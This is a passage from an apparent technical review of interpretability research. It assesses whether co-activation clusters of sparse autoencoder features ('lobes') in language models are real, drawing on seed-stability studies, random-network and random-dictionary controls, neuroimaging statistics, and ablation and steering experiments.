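Paulo and Belrose also learned from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. The lobes come from that collection, so testing whether a different seed would produce the same lobes would require training new SAEs.

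The largest study of seeds gives a less discouraging picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
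|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK (keeps a fixed number of activations) | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

The lobes come from a JumpReLU SAE, although one trained on a larger model. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs and found that features reappear less often in larger dictionaries, which probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Further training made the TopK SAEs more stable, but the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

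Unstable features mattered less to the model. Removing a large number of them from the SAE's reconstruction made the model's predictions only slightly worse, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for their being active less often. Many responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. (When the researchers repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, most of the stable features disappeared.)

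Together, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace (a set of dimensions within the space of activity) across seeds, even though each individual direction was hard to find again. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map with different axes, one using north and east and the other north-east and north-west. To check that SAEs could behave this way, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

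A lobe could therefore be more reproducible than its individual features. If training with a new seed replaced many of the mathematical features with different ones that covered the same subspace, clustering might still produce a math lobe. Gerasimov and colleagues did not cluster their features, so they did not test this. Their result suggests comparing lobes across seeds by the subspaces they cover and the texts that activate them, rather than by matching individual features.

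### Many features for one quantity

Some sets of features divide up a continuous quantity, as map squares divide up a coastline. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied quantities such as years, temperatures and days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Before any SAE is applied, the model's activity for each quantity lies along a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold. Moving the activity along the curve, for instance from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's output smoothly.

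The SAEs broke these shapes into pieces. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. No single feature represented the year. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and think it may partly explain why seeds matter, because there are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces.

Tiling is awkward for any method based on co-activation. Features for Monday and Tuesday belong to the same quantity but may almost never be active on the same token, so a method that looks for features that are active together would separate them. Li and colleagues' long window would help with weekdays, which often appear together in a timetable, but it would help less with years. Features for the 1850s would share blocks with history features, and those for the 2010s with news and software features, so the two groups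 of years could end up in different lobes.

Bhalla and colleagues responded by borrowing the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. For each token, let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between features i and j once the other features are taken into account. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and strongly negative if each is much less likely to be active when the other is. Bhalla and colleagues treat a strong link of either sign as a reason to group two features, which puts the Monday and Tuesday features back in the same group.

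The method can also remove some links that come only from shared subject matter. If the dictionary has a feature that is active on all mathematical text, that feature can account for the connection between "theorem" and Greek letters, and their direct link shrinks to zero. If the dictionary has no such feature, the link remains because the method can't account for the common cause.

Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, weekdays and temperature, and tested whether five measures of similarity would group them correctly. The Ising links and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly. The similarity of the features' directions failed to separate them, and so did the ordinary correlation between their activations. Phi is the same correlation applied to whether features are active at all, so the result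 gives some reason to doubt the lobes. It is only weak evidence, because the test involved nine features and did not use long blocks of text. The researchers regard even their own method as an unreliable workaround until someone designs a better replacement for SAEs.

### Neurons as fixed units

Dictionaries differ because researchers train a second network to describe the language model. The model's own neurons don't vary in this way, since everyone who downloads the model gets the same ones. Researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) stated that the neuron turned out not to be "a natural unit for human understanding".

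By late 2026 several groups were arguing the opposite. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

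On this account, many neurons that seem mixed have grown by small steps from a single theme. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then extended to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The famous neuron for cats and cars seems to have a simpler explanation. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

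Two more systematic studies support part of this. Tigges and colleagues traced which components drive each neuron in a Qwen model and which use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some really were polysemantic. Given a short written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the neuron's subject. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

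*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as a single thing, such as whether the same idiom in two languages is one job or two.

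A pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%, the rise that Tigges and colleagues had accepted in one model. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token was about twenty times as high. Even if each neuron's role is easy to interpret, the computation as a whole might still be very hard to follow.

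Finding lobes by clustering neurons instead of SAE features would remove two of the analyst's choices, the size of the dictionary and its seed. It might also remove the restriction to one layer, since neurons from different layers could be clustered together if their outputs keep their meaning across layers. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, so ablating or amplifying a group of them should be practical. However, MLP neurons would cover less than an SAE trained on the residual stream, which also describes what attention has added.

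If neurons were clustered instead of features, the number of groups, the affinity score, the window and the corpus would matter just as much, and the threshold for counting an activation would probably matter more. Only about 0.25% of the features used for the lobes are active on an average token, and the rest are exactly zero. Neurons in current language models are rarely exactly zero, and even the largest Gemma 3 model needs about a fifth of them on each token. Anyone clustering neurons by co-activation would also have to decide whether a neuron's positive and negative activations can belong to different lobes.

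## Would chance, or an untrained network, also produce lobes?

Li and colleagues compared the match between lobes and feature directions with what they would expect by chance, if features that are active together pointed in unrelated directions. They found differences of 954 and 74 standard deviations, and concluded that "the lobes we see are real and not a statistical fluke". That conclusion holds for this definition of chance, but an untrained network might pass the same tests.

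### What a null hypothesis rules out

A null hypothesis describes how the data would look if some effect were absent. Researchers choose a number that measures the effect, then calculate it for the real data and for many artificial datasets that follow the null. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that score at least as high as the real one. A small p-value is a reason to reject that null, but it doesn't favour any particular alternative. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) gives the example of a null hypothesis that heart sounds are equally loud in still and beating hearts. Recordings would always reject it, but we would learn little about whether heart sounds matter.

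Li and colleagues' null models are weak in a similar way. Shuffling the labels, or drawing new directions once the lobes are fixed, removes every connection between when a feature is active and its direction. But some connection is almost inevitable, because an SAE tends to activate a feature when the model's activations point partly in that feature's direction.

Suppose 16,000 arrows point in random directions on a flat map. Each arrow is a feature, and it is active when the model's activity points roughly the same way. If mathematical text always pushes the activity north and prose always pushes it south, the northern arrows will be active together on mathematics and the southern ones on prose. Clustering by co-activation would then produce a math lobe and a prose lobe that match the arrows' directions almost perfectly, although nobody trained the arrows. Redrawing the arrows after the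 clustering would destroy the match, so both of Li and colleagues' tests would put the original match an enormous number of standard deviations above chance.

The example requires only that the two kinds of text produce different activity, which would happen in almost any network that keeps different words distinguishable, trained or not. In thousands of dimensions, random directions would lean only slightly towards mathematics or prose, so the match would be looser than on the map. The real match may well be stronger than random directions could produce, but neither test measured that.

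### False positives in brain imaging

Neuroscientists have repeatedly found that a result can be far from chance for uninteresting reasons. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity appeared to follow the task. According to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009), Bennett got the idea of analysing the scan while helping an adviser prepare a talk on multiple comparisons.

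A typical brain scan has about 130,000 voxels. If each has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, pure noise will produce about 130 false positives on average. Keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% requires lowering the chance for each voxel to about 0.00004%. Anyone who searches 16,000 features for one that responds to a particular concept faces the same problem.

Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough if the model of the noise is wrong. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) analysed scans of people at rest 3 million times as if the people had been performing a task, so any effect of the task was false. They tested a common method that counts a cluster of neighbouring active voxels as significant if it is larger than noise should produce. The method should have given a false positive in 5% of analyses, but the rate was 50% or more when a voxel needed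 only p < 0.01 to join a cluster (Nichols, *Errata for Cluster failure*, NISOx blog, 2016). With a threshold of 0.001, the rate was much lower but still almost always above 5%.

The method probably failed because noise in distant voxels was more strongly correlated than the software assumed, and because the smoothness of the noise varied across the brain. In a reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* argues that the method fails only with a low threshold, and that this was already well known. Nichols later regretted a sentence that seemed to cast doubt on 40,000 papers. He roughly estimates that 3,500 used the method with a threshold of 0.01 or looser, and that another 13,000 did not correct for multiple tests.

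Permutation tests, which rearrange the real data instead of relying on a formula, mostly gave the correct error rate. They rearrange each person's brain map as a unit, which leaves the pattern within it intact, and the maps are independent of one another. Li and colleagues rearranged features, which are not independent. If an SAE has split one concept into ten similar features, all ten will probably land in the same lobe and point in similar directions, and they will count as ten separate agreements in the test. If the 16,000 features amounted to only 1,600 independent ones, 954 standard deviations would shrink to about 95. That is still overwhelming, so dependence between features might greatly inflate the figure but could hardly account for all of it.

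In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues drew attention to another error, circular analysis or double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of sorting neurons by their activity before a treatment and then comparing how the groups change. Suppose the treatment does nothing and every neuron always fires 10 times a second, but each measurement is randomly 2 too high or 2 too low. The neurons that first measured 8 and those that first measured 12 will both average 10 the next time, so the treatment will appear to have excited the first group and calmed the second.

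The naming of the lobes is partly circular. The algorithm grouped features that were active in the same blocks of text, so each group was almost bound to be unusually active on some kind of text. Finding that kind of text is therefore poor evidence that the group is a natural unit. However, the procedure did not guarantee that the text would be code and mathematics. The comparison with the features' directions is also not circular in this way, because the clustering did not use those directions.

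Rubinov extends the idea of circularity from noise to existing knowledge. An analysis can present something already known as a discovery by testing it against a null model that leaves out the known facts. For example, Rubinov measured a "controllable core", a set of regions that should be easy to activate, in an artificial brain network. The network scored 3.02, while random networks that kept only each region's number of connections had a significantly lower median of 2.72 (p < 0.01). Random networks that also kept the known clusters of regions had a median of 3.00, which was not significantly different from the network's score (p = 0.36). Rubinov judged that 56% of the network neuroscience studies examined had made this kind of error at least once, but did not assess how much it affected their conclusions. For the lobes, the obvious known fact is that documents have subjects and words on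 the same subject appear together.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it makes a natural control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on the trained network and on many randomized copies. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

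With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

Méloux and colleagues tried this with probes on BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 randomized copies, although the later layers came closer. Probes can work on a random network because it still turns "wonderful" and "awful" into different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with good reviews. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomized copies only in the middle layers. The researchers stress that the other layers do contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already present in the vectors for individual tokens.

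The method can also show what training has added. Méloux and colleagues predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activity in Pythia-160M. The model's initial token vectors accounted for about 45% of the variance, and for about 38% after passing through randomized layers. The trained model's final layers did better than the randomized ones by about 25 standard deviations. But Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour may all pass this test.

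Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. A language model described each feature from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which tokens activated it. The descriptions worked about as well for many of the randomized models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The predictions were close to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed even the identity of the words.

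Features in the randomized models tended to respond to a single token, such as "tasks", "small" or "trainers". One responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes" and the surname Dovlatov. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues measured this range by the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which they regard as only a rough guide to how abstract a feature is.

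Single-token features would probably be enough to make a lobe. Features for "theorem", "integral" and "equation" would be active in the same documents in any network, because the documents contain those words. An untrained network could therefore have a math lobe, although Heap and colleagues did not cluster their features to test this. The features in that lobe might also have similar directions. Attention in a random network still mixes earlier tokens into the current one, so the vectors for "theorem" and "integral" would both contain traces of the mathematical words before them.

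### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline froze the feature directions at random values, so only the encoder could learn. Another froze a random encoder. The third let the directions move, but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Much of their work used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, where Li and colleagues found the lobes.

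The table gives their results for one type of SAE at that layer. The probes used one or five features to predict properties of a text, such as its language or topic. In the editing test, the researchers swapped features to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, one feature | Probe, five features | Editing |
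|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

No single baseline tested by Korznikov and colleagues matches fully trained SAEs on every measure, although they say that their baselines match them. The baseline with random directions comes close on probing but does much worse on editing, and the reverse is true of the one with nearly random directions. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing with one feature in 21, and at editing in 20.

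"Near random" directions can also contain more learning than the phrase implies. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component with 0.6 of its length. Two features with unrelated starting points but the same learned component would have a similarity of 0.36, easily enough to create structure among the directions. The baseline with fixed directions is the better control for lobes, and it closely resembles the arrows on the map.

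Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE types they tested, including JumpReLU, the type used for the lobes, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Unlike real features, the artificial ones were active independently of one another, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But if SAEs trained on language models have the same bias, lobes could group the most common features and leave out rarer ones.

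Training clearly changes what SAEs find. Besides the broader features in later layers, Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess than in random ones. The stable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found were mostly absent from an untrained GPT-2. Nobody in these studies checked whether training also adds lobes or makes them match the directions more closely.

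### Stricter tests for lobes

The following tests are proposals. Li and colleagues did not run them, and neither did any of the studies of random networks and dictionaries.

The easiest control to run uses only word counts. Someone could replace the 16,000 features with 16,000 tokens that are about as common, record which tokens appear in each 256-token block of the Pile, and keep the rest of the procedure the same. A code-and-math lobe would very likely appear, and if it did, finding such a lobe among the features would not be evidence about the model. A similar control for the features' directions could use word vectors learned only from which words appear near one another. The model's lobes would then have to match the features' directions more closely than groups of words match their word vectors.

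Researchers could also test **an untrained model** by randomizing Gemma-2-2b, training a new SAE on layer 12, and repeating the clustering and both comparisons with the directions. Keeping the trained token vectors in some copies would separate what the model learned about individual words from what its layers add. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so 20 copies would take about ten days. Clustering the features of their SAEs that have fixed random directions could show how much of the match comes from the way SAEs work.

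A third possibility is to make **surrogates that keep frequency and topic**. Within each source in the Pile, researchers would shuffle which blocks each feature is active in, while keeping the number of active blocks the same. In the earlier example, the "theorem" and Greek-letter features shared 503 blocks. The shuffled versions would also share about 503, so frequency and topic would fully explain the link. If the real features had shared 700 blocks, frequency and topic could not fully explain it, because the shuffled totals would typically vary by only about 11.

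The details of the shuffle matter, as they did for Eklund and colleagues. Blocks from one document resemble each other, so whole documents should move together. Some blocks also activate more features than others, and the surrogates should preserve those differences. The sources are crude topics, so finer topics would make a stricter test. But if every document counted as its own topic, the surrogates would reproduce the data and no lobe could pass.

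Finally, researchers could find the lobes in the Pile, leave them unchanged, and check whether features in the same lobe still co-activate more than features in different lobes on text from another corpus. This would avoid double dipping and expose groupings that depend on quirks of the Pile. But an ordinary second corpus would cover much the same subjects, so a lobe that only tracked subject matter would pass easily. Texts whose subject doesn't match the operation they require would be more informative, such as biographies of mathematicians, which involve little calculation, and questions about which month comes six months after August, which require arithmetic but aren't about mathematics.

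## What happens when a co-active cluster is removed or amplified?

A lobe could pass all of these stricter tests and still be a by-product, a set of features that are reliably active together but that the model hardly uses. Finding out requires changing the lobe and observing the effect. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) gives three explanations for a group of units that are active together, and each predicts a different result when an experimenter removes the group.

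| Why the units are active together | Expected result of removing them |
|---|---|
| They jointly carry out a computation | The model does worse wherever it needs that computation |
| Something earlier in the model drives them all, but they add little that the model doesn't also get elsewhere | Little change |
| They add similar signals, which the rest of the model cancels out | Little change, or even an improvement |

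### Changing China into Nigeria

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that represent a concept, such as China, or a relation, such as "capital city of". They used Gemma-2-2b, the model in which Li and colleagues found the lobes, with a Gemma Scope SAE at each layer.

A typical prompt gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then began a sentence about the capital of China. At each layer, the researchers kept every feature that was among the five most active on at least one token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features active on more than 1% of ordinary text and called each remaining connected set of features a component.

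This is a much stricter kind of co-activation than sharing a block of 256 tokens. Suppose a prompt has 30 tokens and one feature is active only on "China". If a feature in the next layer is also active only on "China", their correlation is 1. If the second feature is just as active on one other token as on "China", the correlation falls to 0.69 and the two features are not linked. This probably helps the method separate concepts from relations, because "China" appears once in the prompt, while a feature for capital cities could be active in all four sentences.

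The components range from a few features to roughly a hundred, and only two or three per prompt had a large effect when the researchers set them to zero. The model normally gave Beijing a probability of 97%. Without the China component, it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries, with Madrid (39%), Warsaw and Rome as its leading answers. Without the capital-city component, its leading answers were "the" (12%), "China" and "Beijing", so the link to China remained but no answer was strongly favored.

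Deng and colleagues then tried to produce specific wrong answers. They ablated the component for the concept or relation in a question and amplified another by adding a fraction of the highest activation recorded for each of its features. For example, when they asked for the main language of China while ablating the China component and amplifying the Nigeria one, the model answered "English". They counted a trial as a success if the answer was right for the new concept or relation.

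| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Five transformations of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

With the larger Gemma 2 9B, the success rates for country facts were 93%, 97% and 92%.

For countries and translation, this is strong evidence that the model uses the information in the components. The new answer was specific, as in the imaginary swap that changed 12 into 13, and changing a random group of features would hardly ever turn a correct answer about China into a correct answer about Nigeria.

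The verb results are much weaker. The 23% for new relations is the average of 81% for giving a verb's first letter, 31% for capitalizing it, and zero for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that a component can work by promoting a certain kind of word, such as capital cities or Spanish words, but that no fixed set of words are synonyms. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found a similar difference in the same model with features chosen by task. They removed each feature in many contexts and compared how the output changed. The changes followed a few common patterns more often for features tied to facts about cities than for features tied to copying or applying a rule from the prompt, where they were mostly scattered. Amplifying a group may therefore be a poor test of whether it performs an operation,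 because the correct output of an operation depends on its input.

### How the researchers chose the components

Deng and colleagues first tried to identify components from published descriptions of their features, which a language model had written from the text that activates each one. The descriptions were often unreliable. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. Some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland, and some for translation languages had descriptions about programming. Naming these components from the descriptions would have given them the wrong names.

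The researchers ablated the country components and chose those that changed the answers in the most interpretable way. For the other two tasks, they combined several influential components that seemed relevant. This makes the ablation examples partly circular. If the researchers chose the China component partly because ablating it replaced Beijing with other capitals, that result can't also confirm the choice. This is less of a problem for the steering results, because they involved amplification as well as ablation and used direct questions instead of the fill-in sentences that had produced the components, although the countries and words were the same.

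The researchers also tried a range of amplification strengths on the test questions and kept the best. This choice explains little of the success in changing the country, since the success rates at the three weakest settings were 87%, 96% and 84%. Changing the word in a translation was more sensitive to strength, with success falling from 75% to 51% and then 18% over the same three settings.

To test specificity, they ablated the components for one question and measured accuracy on others. Accuracy started at 100% on every task.

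| Components ablated | Other country facts | Other translations | Other verb questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verbs | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country components had highly specific effects. Removing the verb components damaged translation almost as much as other verb questions, so calling them verb components on the basis of their effects would be misleading. They might serve a more general function, or they might be so large that removing that many active features would disrupt any task. A matched control could distinguish these possibilities, but Deng and colleagues do not report one.

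They do compare each component with its single most influential feature. That feature alone achieved 83% for new countries, 83% for new relations and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for the full components. The full components worked better, but one feature produced most of the effect.

The word "China" is an obvious shared driver of the features in the China component. Since the residual stream carries information forward, many of the links may join copies of the same information at successive layers. The steering results show that the model uses this information, which rules out Xu's second explanation in its pure form, but they don't show that the component looks up the capital. Amplifying the Nigeria component produced "Abuja", "Naira" or "English" depending on the question, as one would expect if the component specified the country and other parts of the model looked up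 the answer. That makes it a component for a subject, while the relation components are closer to operations, though they too could work by selecting a fact that other parts of the model retrieve.

### Attention heads against random heads

Xu did use random controls, and clustered attention heads instead of features. Each layer has several attention heads, and each one separately determines which earlier tokens to take information from. For each of 2,000 passages, Xu recorded the largest share of attention that each head gave to any single token. Xu counted a head as "on" in a passage if this share was above that head's median across all passages, so every head was on in half of them. Xu then fitted the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues had applied to features, and used spectral clustering to group strongly linked heads.

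In each test, Xu set to zero the outputs of one cluster and of five random sets with the same number of heads. Xu measured accuracy, the target logit and the loss. The target logit is the score the model gives the correct next token before converting scores into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, averaged over the passages. The synthetic text consisted of random words with a repeated pattern to complete.

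| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change in loss, random heads | Change in target logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −1.57 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | −0.64 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, natural, passages used to find the cluster | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.52 |
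| OLMoE, natural, other passages | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +0.24 |

The clearest result comes from OLMo on natural text. Removing ten heads cut its accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing any of the random sets slightly improved the loss, so these ten heads clearly contribute to its performance. In the synthetic test, OLMo was right only 1% of the time before any heads were removed, so it had little accuracy to lose.

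Xu reports that the natural-text result was 36 to 51 standard deviations from the controls, depending on the measure. Five controls are too few to support these figures, because the true spread could plausibly be 0.6 to 3 times the spread in the sample. Ranking the cluster against the controls instead, as Méloux and colleagues did with randomized networks, gives a p-value of at least 1/6, or 0.17. The size of the drop in accuracy is better evidence than the number of standard deviations.

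The location of the controls is a more serious weakness. All ten heads were in OLMo's first two layers, but Xu drew the controls from the whole model. Only 22 of the 246 remaining heads are in those two layers, so a control contained fewer than one of them on average. Early heads may matter more simply because every later layer builds on their output. In the two synthetic tests, Xu drew the controls from the same layers as the cluster, and the cluster's effect on the loss was only about two standard deviations worse than the controls'. Those tests also used different text and clusters, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that location could explain much of the natural-text result.

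Xu also used existing knowledge to decide which clusters to test. Earlier work had classified some heads by what they attend to, such as the first token or the previous one. Xu chose the number of clusters that best matched these types, then favoured a cluster whose classified heads shared one type, as well as clusters with strong internal links. The tests show that co-activation combined with such knowledge can find heads that matter, but they are weaker evidence about a typical cluster.

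### Why the loss and the logit disagreed

When Xu removed nine heads from Pythia on natural text, the target logit fell by 3.00, more than 52 standard deviations beyond the controls, but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes the small rise in overall loss to redundancy, arguing that the heads are essential to a specific computation but that later layers partly reconstruct their contribution.

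The definition of the loss suggests a simpler possibility. If z is the score of each token in the vocabulary, then for each prediction:

loss = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z(target)

The loss is the log-sum-exp of all the logits minus the target's logit. If every logit falls by 3, both terms fall by 3, so the loss and the prediction stay the same. In Pythia, the target's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of competing tokens therefore fell almost as much as the target's. Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure of damage, but it can fall a long way without any damage.

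Accuracy doesn't have this problem, because lowering every score equally leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged. It dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the ablation did some harm. The loss may not have reflected this harm because it also improves when a model becomes less confident in its mistakes. Suppose the correct token's probability falls from 50% to 20% in one passage and rises from 0.1% to 0.25% in another. The average loss stays the same, but the model may now get the first passage wrong and will almost certainly still get the second wrong. Pythia must have been confidently wrong in many passages before the ablation, because its loss of 5.96 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.3% for the correct token, even though it was right 28% of the time.

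### A cluster that passed its statistical test

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router that determines which of them process each token. When Xu clustered the heads using all the natural text, the clusters were unrelated to the known head types. Xu suspected that the heads grouped differently depending on which experts the text was routed through, and so sorted the passages into four sets by the experts they used and clustered the heads separately in each set.

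In one set of 637 passages, the clusters scored 0.191 for agreement with the known types, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. As a baseline, Xu sorted the passages into four random sets ten times and kept the best score each time. Those scores averaged 0.085, about 3 standard deviations below the clusters' score.

Xu then removed a cluster of 22 heads found in these passages, and the loss improved. It improved almost twice as much on the other passages, where the cluster was supposed to matter less. This seems to fit Xu's third explanation, that the model would do as well or better without what the group contributes.

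The failure is less clear-cut than Xu suggests. On the cluster's own passages, the target logit fell by 1.52. Xu counts such a fall as damage in the other models but as an effect in the wrong direction here. Accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, no more than expected from removing random heads. As in Pythia, the model may have become less confident in its errors without making better predictions. Still, there is no sign that these heads are particularly useful for the passages in which Xu found them. The null concerned whether the clusters matched known head types, and only 2 of the 22 heads had a known type.

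Xu also removed heads from copies of the models saved during training, and found that a head's attention pattern was a poor guide to when it had begun to matter. In an early copy of OLMo, the heads that would eventually attend to the first token did not yet do so, but removing them already reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. In an early copy of Pythia, removing heads that already attended strongly to the previous token did not reduce accuracy.

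### Biological modules without regulatory logic

Clusters based on co-activation can also make good sense to an expert but lack the relationships the expert cares about most. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which resemble language models but learn from records of gene activity in individual cells. Clustering features that were active together gave 141 modules in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT. Many corresponded to recognizable biology, such as cell division, immune signalling or metabolism.

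Kendiukhov also tested whether Geneformer represents which genes control which. He ran the model on data from cells in which experimenters had suppressed one gene at a time, and checked which features changed. At least one feature changed for 92 of the 100 genes tested. But 48 of the 100 were genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that turn particular genes up or down. For only 3 of those 48 (6%) did features associated with the factor's known target genes change. With an SAE trained on more kinds of tissue, the number rose to 5.

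Genes often rise and fall together because something else controls them all, much as the features for "theorem" and Greek letters are active together because a page is about mathematics. A model could learn these patterns and form coherent modules from them without learning what causes what. However, the test was demanding, because suppressing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average, which left little to match, and the list of known targets is incomplete. A module could also have a specific function inside the model without matching how cells regulate their genes.

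Kendiukhov ablated 50 individual features in Geneformer but no modules. Ablating the typical feature affected the genes in its label 2.4 times as much as other genes. Kendiukhov also cautions that sharing a module is weak evidence that two features are related, because 6 to 12 modules cover nearly all the features in a Geneformer layer. Sharing a lobe is even weaker evidence when a layer is divided into only two or three lobes.

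### Grouping neurons by their influence

Another approach clusters units that influence the same predictions, whether or not they are unusually active together. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this for MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the model's most likely next token, and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They then grouped neurons that appeared together in these lists more often than expected by chance.

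One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the predictions drastically, while removing six random neurons usually did almost nothing. In the opposite test, the researchers removed all 86,016 neurons in the six layers involved except these six and four others that matter for almost every prompt, and the predictions hardly changed. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Xu tested whether a group was sufficient in this way. Passing such a test is stronger evidence that a group has an operation of its own, because it shows that the other MLP neurons in those layers are not needed for the prediction.

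The method also found groups for addition and multiplication. For the prompt "are 43 active cases (40 at the border and", removing eight neurons changed the model's answer from "three" to "four". Overall, the groups could account for at least one layer's contribution in 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for random groups.

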